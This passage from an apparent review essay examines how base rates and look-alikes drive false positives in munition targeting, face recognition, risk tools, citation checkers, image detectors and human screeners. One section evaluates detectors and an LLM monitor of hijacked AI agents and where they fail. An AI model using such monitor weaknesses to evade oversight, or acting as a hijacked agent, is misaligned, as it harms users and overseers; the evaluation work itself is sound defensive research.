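The cap slightly lowers the chance of hitting the target in the first two settings, but greatly lowers it in the last. In the last setting, the munition spirals outward from the target's most likely position and has to continue to a radius of 5 units, although the target is almost certainly within 1.5. Most of the look-alikes lie further out. A munition that fails to recognise the target near the centre will go on to attack something else, unless its threshold is so strict that it would hardly ever recognise the target.

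Changing the threshold during the flight solves this. The best schedule in effect switches the sensor off after the munition has covered the likely area. Ending the search earlier gives much of the same benefit. According to Kish and colleagues' formulas, a munition that stopped at a radius of 1 unit and recognised 70% of targets would have a 54% chance of a correct attack and a 19% chance of a false one. In the other two settings, where the ratio of targets to look-alikes is the same everywhere, changing the threshold improved the chance of a correct attack by at most 3.6%.

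Without a cap, the best schedule in the first two settings gradually loosens the threshold until, near the end of the flight, the munition attacks anything it meets. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It is optimal because the calculation assigns no value to an unused munition and no penalty to a false attack beyond the loss of the weapon. The cap is the only part of the calculation that accounts for harm to whoever is attacked.

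The cap also assumes that the area contains a target. If the intelligence was wrong and there was no target, the chance of a false attack in the first setting would rise from 20% to 27%, because no correct attack could end the munition's search early. In the second setting, it would rise from 10% to 19%. A planner who is unsure whether there is a target should set the cap using the formula for an area with no target, 1 − e^(−rA).

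Sometimes no sensor setting is acceptable. Kish imagines a commander who wants more than a 50% chance of attacking a target and less than a 30% chance of attacking anything else. The analysts use a map of look-alike density to make the sensor stricter where look-alikes are more common, but they find no schedule of sensor settings that meets both demands, even for a vehicle with several warheads. They can still show the commander how far to relax one demand to meet the other. This analysis assumes that the density map is right.

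### When a second check helps

Requiring two munitions to agree also reduces false attacks. If each recognises 80% of targets and mistakes 10% of look-alikes for targets, and their errors are independent, both will confirm 64% of targets and 1% of look-alikes, which raises the likelihood ratio from 8 to 64.

Whether confirmation is worthwhile depends on how much clutter there is. Jacques compares two munitions that attack separately with two that attack only if they agree, where each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying what it hits. At a false attack rate of 0.05 per km², confirmation raises the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49%. At 0.005 per km², it lowers the chance from 72% to 70%, because there are few false attacks to prevent and the pair overlooks more real targets. These figures measure only military success, so someone who also cared about bystanders would want confirmation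 at lower false attack rates than they suggest.

They also assume independent errors, and Jacques explains why real errors are not independent. In his example with three kinds of look-alike, the easiest kind to reject makes up 60% of the objects and the most deceptive kind 30%. Among objects that one munition has falsely reported, the easiest kind makes up only 30% and the most deceptive kind 60%, because the deceptive kind produces most of the false reports. A second munition will therefore falsely report 14.5% of these objects, not 10%, so the two together confirm 1.45% of look-alikes instead of 1%. With three munitions the figure is about 0.26% instead of 0.1%. Each additional check falls further short of the tenfold reduction that independent errors would give.

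In the extreme case, one look-alike in ten fools this kind of sensor every time and the rest never do. A single munition still falsely reports 10% of look-alikes, but another munition of the same type confirms all of those errors. If each munition independently misses a fifth of the real targets, the pair's likelihood ratio is 6.4, which is worse than the 8 for one munition alone. A second check improves precision only if it confirms the first one's correct reports more often than its false ones. Jacques recommends that munitions fly offset paths or approach from different directions, which reduces the correlation but does not remove it.

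Dunkel simulated eight munitions that either acted alone, attacked any target another munition had identified, or looked at an object more than once before any of them attacked it. With repeated looks, false attacks stayed low even as clutter increased. Repeated looks destroyed fewer targets than acting alone when the false attack rate was below 0.005 per km², and more when it was above that.

Sharing identifications without checking them was the worst arrangement for destroying targets, because too many munitions attacked the same object. One munition's mistake could also lead others to attack the wrong object. Above about 0.01 false attacks per km², the munitions did not attack at all under the best settings for this arrangement.

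Those comparisons come from a second round of simulations. In the first, munitions acting alone generally did at least as well as the others at destroying targets. Dunkel thought the results looked wrong and revised the decision rules and the optimisation goals. The crossover at 0.005 may therefore occur only with the revised design. Repeated looks reduced false attacks in both rounds, so that finding is better supported.

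A more independent check is often slower. McCray (2017), in *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, considers searches of the sea floor, such as the hunt for a missing airliner. A sonar sweep covers a wide area but cannot tell wreckage from rocks or rubbish, so the searchers send down a vehicle with a camera to identify each object the sonar detects. Every look-alike they inspect takes time away from searching elsewhere. If each inspection takes an hour, 50 look-alikes take 50 hours, however reliable the camera is.

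McCray re-estimates the density of look-alikes as contacts come in, instead of relying on the map made beforehand. In simulations with 15 to 20 look-alikes, this raised the chance of finding the target from 68% to 80%. The method assumes that the target lies within a patch of unusually dense clutter, as an aircraft might lie within its own debris. McCray warns that the gain depends on this assumption being roughly right.

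### Larger databases contain closer look-alikes

Nobody has to move a face recognition system to a busier place to expose it to more look-alikes. Adding people to its database is enough. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives a formula for searches on behalf of someone who is not enrolled. Let m₁ be the chance that the system wrongly matches the searched face to any one person in a demographic group, and n₁ the number of people enrolled from that group. Then

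false matches per search = m₁n₁ + m₂n₂ + m₃n₃ + …

This has the same form as Jacques's sum, with the number of people enrolled in place of the density of each kind of look-alike. When the total is small, it is approximately the chance that a search returns any false match. With a false match rate of one in a million, a database of 24,000 similar people would produce a false match in about 2.4% of searches. A database of 49 million would produce an average of 49 false matches per search. The linear formula is an approximation, and NIST notes that some algorithms do not follow it.

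Police often look at the closest match whatever its score. A larger database then gives them the same number of candidates, but the best wrong candidate looks more like the person sought. This matters because a witness may make the next check, and witnesses also judge by appearance.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 104 students in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Each student learned a man's face by sorting photographs, then looked for him in a lineup of six. In the lineups that left him out, one photograph was the closest match an algorithm found in a database of other people. Students wrongly picked that photograph 8% of the time when the database held 500 images, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held 24,000. When they picked anyone from these lineups, they were about as confident with the largest database as with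 the smallest, and somewhat more confident than with the middle one.

The experiment used only eight faces, all of Black men, and found no clear difference between the two smaller databases, so it does not establish how quickly the error grows. Real databases are far larger. Michigan police searched 49 million photographs in the case that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest.

Both the algorithm and the witness tend to mistake a close look-alike for the culprit, so an investigator who treats them as independent will overestimate how strong the evidence is when they agree. Indiana now forbids police to hold a lineup for a suspect found through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. Evidence such as a phone record or an alibi helps because its errors have little to do with the suspect's appearance. Argueta and colleagues believe that a law like Indiana's might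 have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

### How heavy policing creates look-alikes

For a tool that predicts violence from criminal records, a look-alike is a harmless person whose record resembles a dangerous person's. The number of look-alikes in a group depends partly on how closely the police watch that group. Pollanen models a tool that counts ten markers, such as earlier arrests and missed court dates, and flags anyone who has enough of them. Pollanen compares two groups, each with 3% of people who will commit a violent offence. Dangerous people have similar records in both groups, but among harmless people, each marker appears in 15% of records in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one.

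| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

The markers are only 2.3 times as common among harmless people in the heavily policed group as in the other group, but the false positive rate is 13 times as high. A flag requires several markers at once, so a moderate increase in how common each one is greatly increases the chance of crossing the threshold. Pollanen proves that if the markers are independent and the tool keeps requiring the same fraction of them, the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates grows exponentially with the number of markers. At any threshold, the likelihood ratio is lower for the heavily policed group.

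The result depends slightly on the assumption that dangerous people's records are the same in both groups. If heavy policing also added markers to dangerous people's records, the tool would catch more of them. In Pollanen's variant, sensitivity in the heavily policed group rises to about 72%, and the difference in precision narrows from sixfold to fivefold.

Pollanen roughly checks the model against the COMPAS scores from Broward County. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and a false positive rate 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). The model predicts this kind of amplification, but the comparison cannot show that policing caused it, and Pollanen does not claim that policing did. The data record arrests, so heavier policing could also affect who appears to have reoffended.

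## Tests of machines with the mix of cases varied

The munitions in those calculations had hypothetical error rates. Testers can measure how often real software wrongly flags each kind of non-target, then calculate its precision for any base rate and mix of look-alikes, but few do this.

### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. Attackers can sometimes take control of an agent, so security teams use detectors that read the record of its actions and flag sessions that look hijacked. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests several detectors on AgentDrift, a public collection of 12,536 sessions generated by a language model. It contains 5,536 hijacked sessions, 4,000 ordinary harmless ones and 1,500 look-alikes, which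 the collection calls hard negatives. The rest are failed attacks, which the researchers scored separately.

Each detector's threshold was set to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data and was not adjusted afterwards. A threshold tuned on the test data gives results that no user could reproduce.

One detector identifies hijacked sessions from the tools an agent used and features of its behaviour, such as the length of the session. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.879. It caught 77% of the 831 hijacked sessions in the test set and wrongly flagged 19% of the 825 harmless ones, so about 80% of its flags were right. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its flags would be right at the same error rates.

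Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions. The researchers measured the false positive rate on each kind of session, so they could also vary the mix of harmless sessions while holding the attack rate at 2%.

| Harmless sessions | Share wrongly flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| All hard negatives | 38.7% | 3.9% |

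Precision falls as much from the top row to the bottom one as it would if the attack rate dropped from 2% to 0.6% with ordinary sessions only. Anyone with their own estimates can put them into the formula in place of the 2% and the 27%, which are not estimates of what a company would meet. With 5% hard negatives, for example, precision would be about 11%.

A more elaborate detector, which uses the order of the agent's tool calls, wrongly flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions. It caught 68% of hijacked sessions, short of the intended 80%. At a 2% attack rate, 24% of the sessions it flagged were hijacked.

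That advantage depended on familiar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tools' names, to imitate a workplace whose tools were all missing from the training data, this detector's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The area under its ROC curve fell from 0.936 to 0.674, which made the best of the three detectors the worst. The combined detector fell to 0.787, and a simpler one that ignores tool names stayed at 0.830. Axelsson had suspected that intrusion detectors looked good because nobody tested them on unfamiliar harmless activity, and here unfamiliarity alone made the detector flag most harmless sessions as hijacked. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the false positive rate between 5% and 7%, but the detector still became worse at telling hijacked sessions from harmless ones.

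The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it on AgentDrift and on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by real agents. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it caught 87% of hijacked sessions in AgentDrift and 88% in AgentDojo, but it wrongly flagged 31% of harmless sessions in AgentDrift and 3.8% in AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 5% on AgentDrift and 32% on AgentDojo. The base rate is the same and the sensitivity almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the harmless sessions. The size of the gap is uncertain because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions, and the precision there could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%.

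Published evaluations rarely test for either effect. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous cases. None of the eleven varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second source. The combined detector would have a precision of 44% if anomalies made up 16% of cases and 96% if they made up 86%. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed better evaluations.

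### Citation checkers

Language models sometimes invent references, and conferences have started to screen for invented ones. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker on its submissions, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, and reported a significant false positive rate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a test of such checkers built from 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct. The others each contain one of 14 kinds of error, from an invented paper to a real one with the wrong authors.

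Kim and colleagues tested twelve language models without access to databases, and a simple program that looks up each paper's identifier. False positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The table shows the results for four of the models on the main test set, and the resulting precision at three base rates. Kim and colleagues consider a base rate of 2% realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Correct references flagged | Precision at 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
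|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 6% | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

The checkers rank in the same order in every column because, at any given base rate, a higher likelihood ratio means higher precision. A test set in which most references are bad can therefore show which checker is most precise, but not whether it is precise enough to use. About 60% of DeepSeek-V3.2's flags were correct on the main test set, where more than half of the references were bad, compared with fewer than 3% at a 2% base rate.

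The most precise checker isn't always the best choice. Among 10,000 references with 200 bad ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 95 and wrongly flag 490. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 86 more but wrongly flag about 1,020 more, or 12 extra false flags for each extra catch. Conference organizers who consider a missed fabrication worse than 12 false flags should prefer Claude. At a 5% base rate, Claude would add fewer than five false flags for each extra catch, so the better choice can depend on the base rate even though the ranking by precision does not.

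Changing the look-alikes can affect some checkers much more than others. To a language model, a real paper published after its training data ends may look like an invented one. When Kim and colleagues used correct references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and seven other models had rates of 60% to 89%. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 7%. It may have learned to handle unfamiliar papers, or it may have seen these papers in training. The test can't fully separate the two explanations.

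The 7% also comes from a run in May 2026. By September, the same model's false positive rate on the main test set had risen from 7.2% to 15.4%, apparently because the hosted service had changed. Anyone who relies on a hosted model would need to repeat the measurement from time to time.

With access to databases, the models caught more bad references but also flagged more correct ones. With lookups, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the bad references and flagged 48% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate more than tripled, to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference when any one database had no record of it, and every database lacks many real papers. Letting any one check raise a flag is the opposite of requiring two munitions to agree before an attack, and it means each additional check adds its own false positives.

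Kim and colleagues got much better results from a fixed program that settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this system caught 99% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the correct ones, so its precision would be about 35% at a 2% base rate. But they developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat the result as an upper limit.

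Their results also depend on what counts as a target, and conferences have not agreed on a definition. A real paper cited with the wrong conference is a fabrication under one definition but a harmless slip, and so a look-alike, under another. If flags on such references count as false accusations, the fixed program alone ranks above the two-stage arrangement.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

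Two systems that are equally accurate in a balanced test can perform very differently in use. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with their own system, which combines that detector's scores with those of several others. The test used 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 generated faces.

| | Single detector | Combined system |
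|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the balanced test | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Generated faces missed, of 1,000 | 99 | 40 |
| Real faces wrongly flagged, of 1,000 | 7 | 66 |
| Precision if 1% of images are generated | 57% | 13% |
| Precision if 0.1% are generated | 11% | 1.4% |

The combined system misses fewer than half as many generated faces as the single detector, but it wrongly flags nine times as many real ones. Among 10,000 images, 100 of them generated, it would catch six more generated faces and raise almost 600 more false alarms. The single detector's precision of 57% at that base rate is estimated from only seven errors, so the true value could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. Even 39% is three times the combined system's precision.

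Singh and colleagues also tried flagging an image whenever any detector did. Accuracy fell to 72%, because one detector wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces and the combined rule therefore flagged them too.

### A base rate that varied in practice

In all these tests, the researchers measured error rates in one mix of cases and calculated the precision in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checks such a calculation against real data. The program it tests searches stock-market prices for the moments when official economic news came out. It accepts a moment if the price moves far enough in the next two minutes, and government calendars show whether there was an announcement.

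One program was tested on three lists of candidate dates for economic announcements. Every date on the list of US Federal Reserve meetings had an announcement, and all the program's detections were correct. On a list of first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, 9% of its detections were false. On a list of mid-month working days, about 10% of which had an inflation report, 82% of its detections were false.

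The average precision on the two easier lists, 95.5%, was a poor predictor of precision on the last list, which was 18.3%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%. The program's perfect precision on the Federal Reserve list was not evidence of quality, because that list had no non-targets to flag.

Random movement alone passes the program's test 36% of the time. The rule requires a move of ten times the price's typical variation, but Huang and colleagues point out that this variation is measured over one second. Over two minutes, prices ordinarily drift by about 11 times as much. Bayes' rule worked well here because large chance movements were about equally common on both lists that contained non-targets. The program accepted 31% of the non-targets among the first Fridays and 35% of those on the mid-month list. If one list had covered a financial crisis, when large moves are routine, a false positive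 rate taken from the other would have given the wrong answer.

### Builders choose the look-alikes

A measured false positive rate applies to the non-targets that the test's builders included, and they can make the task too easy without meaning to. One of the agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, which reads the full text of each session, scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and wrongly flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions. It succeeded because the data generator had used a different template for each kind of session. The text "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones. The same detector did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

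The face images had a similar flaw. Singh and colleagues discovered late in their work that the real photographs they checked all had one compression setting and the generated faces all had another, so a program could have separated them by compression alone. Before finding this, they had tested the systems on 80 screenshots from another source. The area under the single detector's ROC curve fell from 0.996 to 0.456, and none of the systems was clearly better than guessing. The detectors may have relied on the compression, or they may have been unable to handle a new kind of image.

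HALLMARK includes a correct reference only if its title appears in at least two databases. This is a sensible check on the labels, but it leaves out obscure real papers, which are among the most likely to be mistaken for fabricated ones. False positive rates at a real conference could therefore be higher than those in the table.

Builders can also make a test too hard. If hard negatives are much rarer in a company's traffic than in AgentDrift, the detectors will do better on that traffic than they did on the test. Adding hard negatives makes a test harder, but to make it more realistic, the builders would need to know how common each kind of look-alike is where the detector will be used.

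### Live facial recognition

A scanner in a public place is exposed to whatever look-alikes walk past. Live facial recognition compares each passing face with a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity exceeds a threshold. The system only refers cases to officers, who decide whether to stop the person. At the Cardiff football final in 2017, 93% of the alerts were wrong, but recent police figures are very different.

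The most detailed recent figures on live facial recognition come from London, where the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment. From 6 January to 7 September, the entries add up to about 4.07 million faces and 2,435 alerts, of which the force confirmed 13 as false. The other recent figures also come from police forces. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives the count for Sussex, and its *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* covers fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology, covers a British Transport Police trial. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) summarises a five-month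 trial in Western Australia.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 2017 | 170,000 | 173 | 2,297 | 13,500 |
| London, January to September 2026 | 4,070,000 | about 2,420 | 13 | 3.2 |
| Croydon fixed cameras (may overlap with the row above) | 470,000 | at least 173 arrests | 1 | 2.1 |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
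| London railway stations | 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Western Australia | 1,381,000 | at least 122 arrests | 9 | 6.5 |

In London, more than 99% of alerts were correct, although fewer than one face in 1,600 produced an alert. Even if correct alerts had been 180 times rarer, they would still have outnumbered the false ones. The system also worked in very dense crowds. At four sites on 30 and 31 August, the days of the Notting Hill Carnival, cameras scanned about 293,000 faces and produced 221 alerts, one of which was confirmed as false. A classifier can still be workable when targets are rare in a crowd of strangers, if its false positive rate is low enough.

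Several choices keep that rate low and the base rate up. The Metropolitan Police used the same threshold, 0.64, throughout. Its watchlists held between about 15,000 and 19,000 people. By the database-size formula, a list 100 times as long would produce about 320 false alerts per million faces at that threshold. Nearly all the deployments were in places the force classes as crime hotspots, where wanted people are presumably more common than in the city as a whole.

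The trial at railway stations had nearly the same false alert rate as the London deployments but no correct alerts, so its precision was zero. The watchlist and equipment may also have differed between the two. Police in Sussex called the system "100 percent" accurate, but at London's false alert rate, scanning 180,000 faces would produce only 0.6 false alerts on average, so having none is not evidence of a better system.

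Police usually divide false alerts by faces scanned, which gives very small numbers. In a trial in Western Australia, nine errors among 1.38 million faces gave an error rate of 0.00065%, though Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated it. To judge how far to trust an alert, an officer would need to divide false alerts by all alerts instead. The trial led to 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate alert and no other alerts were correct, about 3% of alerts were false. The police commissioner said that nobody was arrested because of a false alert, but that each one led to an interaction with the person.

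The London log includes about 40 alerts that the force counted as true but did not confirm. Even if all of them were wrong, 98% of alerts were correct. The log also omits wanted people who pass the cameras without triggering an alert, which is a more serious gap because the system's sensitivity cannot be calculated without them. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts partly by missing more targets. To find out how many more, testers would have to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them through the crowd.

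The totals also don't show who bears the errors. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force's annual report for the year to September 2025 listed ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and eight of the ten people were Black. The force said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the imbalance unless Black people made up more than about 44% of the faces scanned. Even if chance is ruled out, the software may not be the only cause, because a person is more likely to falsely match someone on a watchlist that includes many people from the same group.

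False alerts may also cluster by place. Two of the 13 false alerts in 2026 came from the high street in Harlesden, where the cameras scanned about 17,000 faces. The rate per face scanned there was 36 times the London average, but two errors are too few to establish a difference, especially when the site was picked out from so many.

### A false alarm at a school

A weapon scanner's task is harder in some ways than searching for a wanted person. Most strangers look nothing like that person, but people constantly hold objects and move their hands in ways that could suggest a gun. At a school, the base rate of guns is also close to zero.

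In October 2025, Omnilert, an AI system that searches security-camera footage for guns, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived and drew their guns. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars came and officers ordered him to the ground.

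According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the student's hand movement, not the bag, had triggered the alert, and that the system had not shown racial bias. The Inspector General's report recommended more training for the people who use the system. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often the system is wrong, which would require knowing the number of alerts and the amount of footage searched. It is also little evidence for or against bias, which is a difference in error rates between groups.

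The school district had people review the machine's alerts before police were called, and they judged this one correctly. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert sent the alert for review at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three safety officials had examined and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, that should have ended the matter. But other staff also receive the alerts for information, and at 7:17 the principal reported this one to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

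## Experiments on people who search for rare targets or check alerts

At Kenwood High School, officials reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it within two minutes. When targets are rare and look-alikes are common, the usual remedy is to pass doubtful cases to a person. The lowest-cost policies in the earlier calculation relied on people deciding every referred case correctly. In experiments, people make many errors on such cases, and the number depends on how rare the targets are and how the machine has behaved so far.

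### Missing rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in pictures loosely modelled on X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport security officers are also susceptible to it.

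The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The two readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, since the first took place in a working clinic and the second in an experiment. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* estimates that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in screening.

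People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone who is good at catching common kinds of fraud may therefore miss an unusual one.

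People do not always miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

### Why people miss them

The leading explanation is that people use two thresholds. One, which psychologists call the criterion, is how much evidence they need before calling something a target. The other is how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and stop sooner.

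There is strong evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, meaning that they need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made the criterion stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but had no clear effect on how well people could tell targets from non-targets. Radiologists and security officers did not differ detectably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true average could be lower.

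When targets are rare, a stricter criterion for reporting them is partly sensible. Suppose a searcher misses 7% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of non-targets when half the cases are targets. If the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of the same width, this person would make the fewest errors at 1% prevalence by missing about 53% of targets, because false alarms would then fall to about one non-target in 800. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30%, so they were less strict than this optimum. But radiologists and baggage screeners should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, and people have little voluntary control over the shift to a stricter criterion, according to Scientific American.

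Researchers disagree more about the rest of the explanation. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the role of early stopping when the display is moving. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Some laboratory misses may also be slips of the hand. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "absent" can start responding too quickly out of habit.

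### Attempts to reduce the misses

Most simple remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments that tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped people find rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased false alarms, as would happen if people used a looser criterion for reporting a target.

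Feedback can also make the problem worse because, when targets are rare, most of it confirms that nothing was there, which encourages people to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. Many workplaces give little immediate feedback, so the effect may be smaller there than in these experiments. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead start to count more things as targets when real ones become rare.

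Inserting known targets into the work has had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that adding these targets and giving feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often people had seen that kind of target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

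Adding more people can increase misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined data from students who classified white blood cells as cancerous or harmless. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. A majority vote finds a target only if most of the voters would have found it alone.

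Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Workers also got feedback on cells with known answers. When 20% of these feedback cells were cancerous and workers answered yes or no, groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Increasing the share of cancerous feedback cells to 50% reduced misses but raised false alarms.

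Asking for probabilities worked even better after the researchers recalibrated them. The groups' average probabilities were consistently too low, so many cancerous cells fell below the 50% cut-off. After recalibration, the groups missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless ones, even with the original feedback. The labels matter because developers train classifiers on them. Image classifiers trained on the original yes-or-no labels missed 24% of cancerous cells.

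### Look-alikes slow the search

Duncan and Humphreys (1989), in *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, found that each additional item slows a search more if the non-targets resemble the target, and more still if the non-targets differ from one another. A red letter stands out among green ones however many there are. But people have to examine varied near-copies of a target almost one by one, so anyone who stops after a fixed time will have checked a smaller share of a cluttered scene.

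When a classifier sends reviewers only the cases it flags, it filters out most of the easy non-targets and leaves the look-alikes. Reviewers will therefore probably make more errors per case than they would on a random sample, as the students did when a larger database put closer look-alikes into their photo lineups.

### Misreading a positive result

Even someone who examines every alert may misjudge how likely it is to be correct. In *Interpretation by physicians of clinical laboratory results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a 5% false positive rate. They had to give the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was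 95%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

Gerd Gigerenzer and others replied that much of the difficulty comes from stating the problem in percentages. They recommend natural frequencies, which are counts of people. For example, of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so about one positive result in 51 is correct. The counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to apply it.

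Stating the problem in natural frequencies helps, but the size of the improvement varies. In *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, Cosmides and Tooby (1996) gave students versions of the Harvard problem. The share who solved it rose from 12% with the original wording to 76% with a clear frequency version. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave doctors several diagnostic problems, and the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 46%. In *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning*, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) reviewed 35 articles and found that an average of 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so most people still get the answer wrong even with the better wording.

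### The "cry wolf" effect

People who work with an alarm every day can learn how often it is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and automation*, considered a warning system that catches 99.9% of hazards and gives a false alarm in about 6% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, the system produces about 59 false alarms for every real one. They warned that operators may come to ignore such a system or switch it off, the "cry wolf" effect.

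Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* that most volunteers, while busy with another task, responded to about the same proportion of alarms as were true. In the earlier example, 16% of the 590 flags are right. A reviewer who checked a random 16% of them would see only about 15 of the 95 targets.

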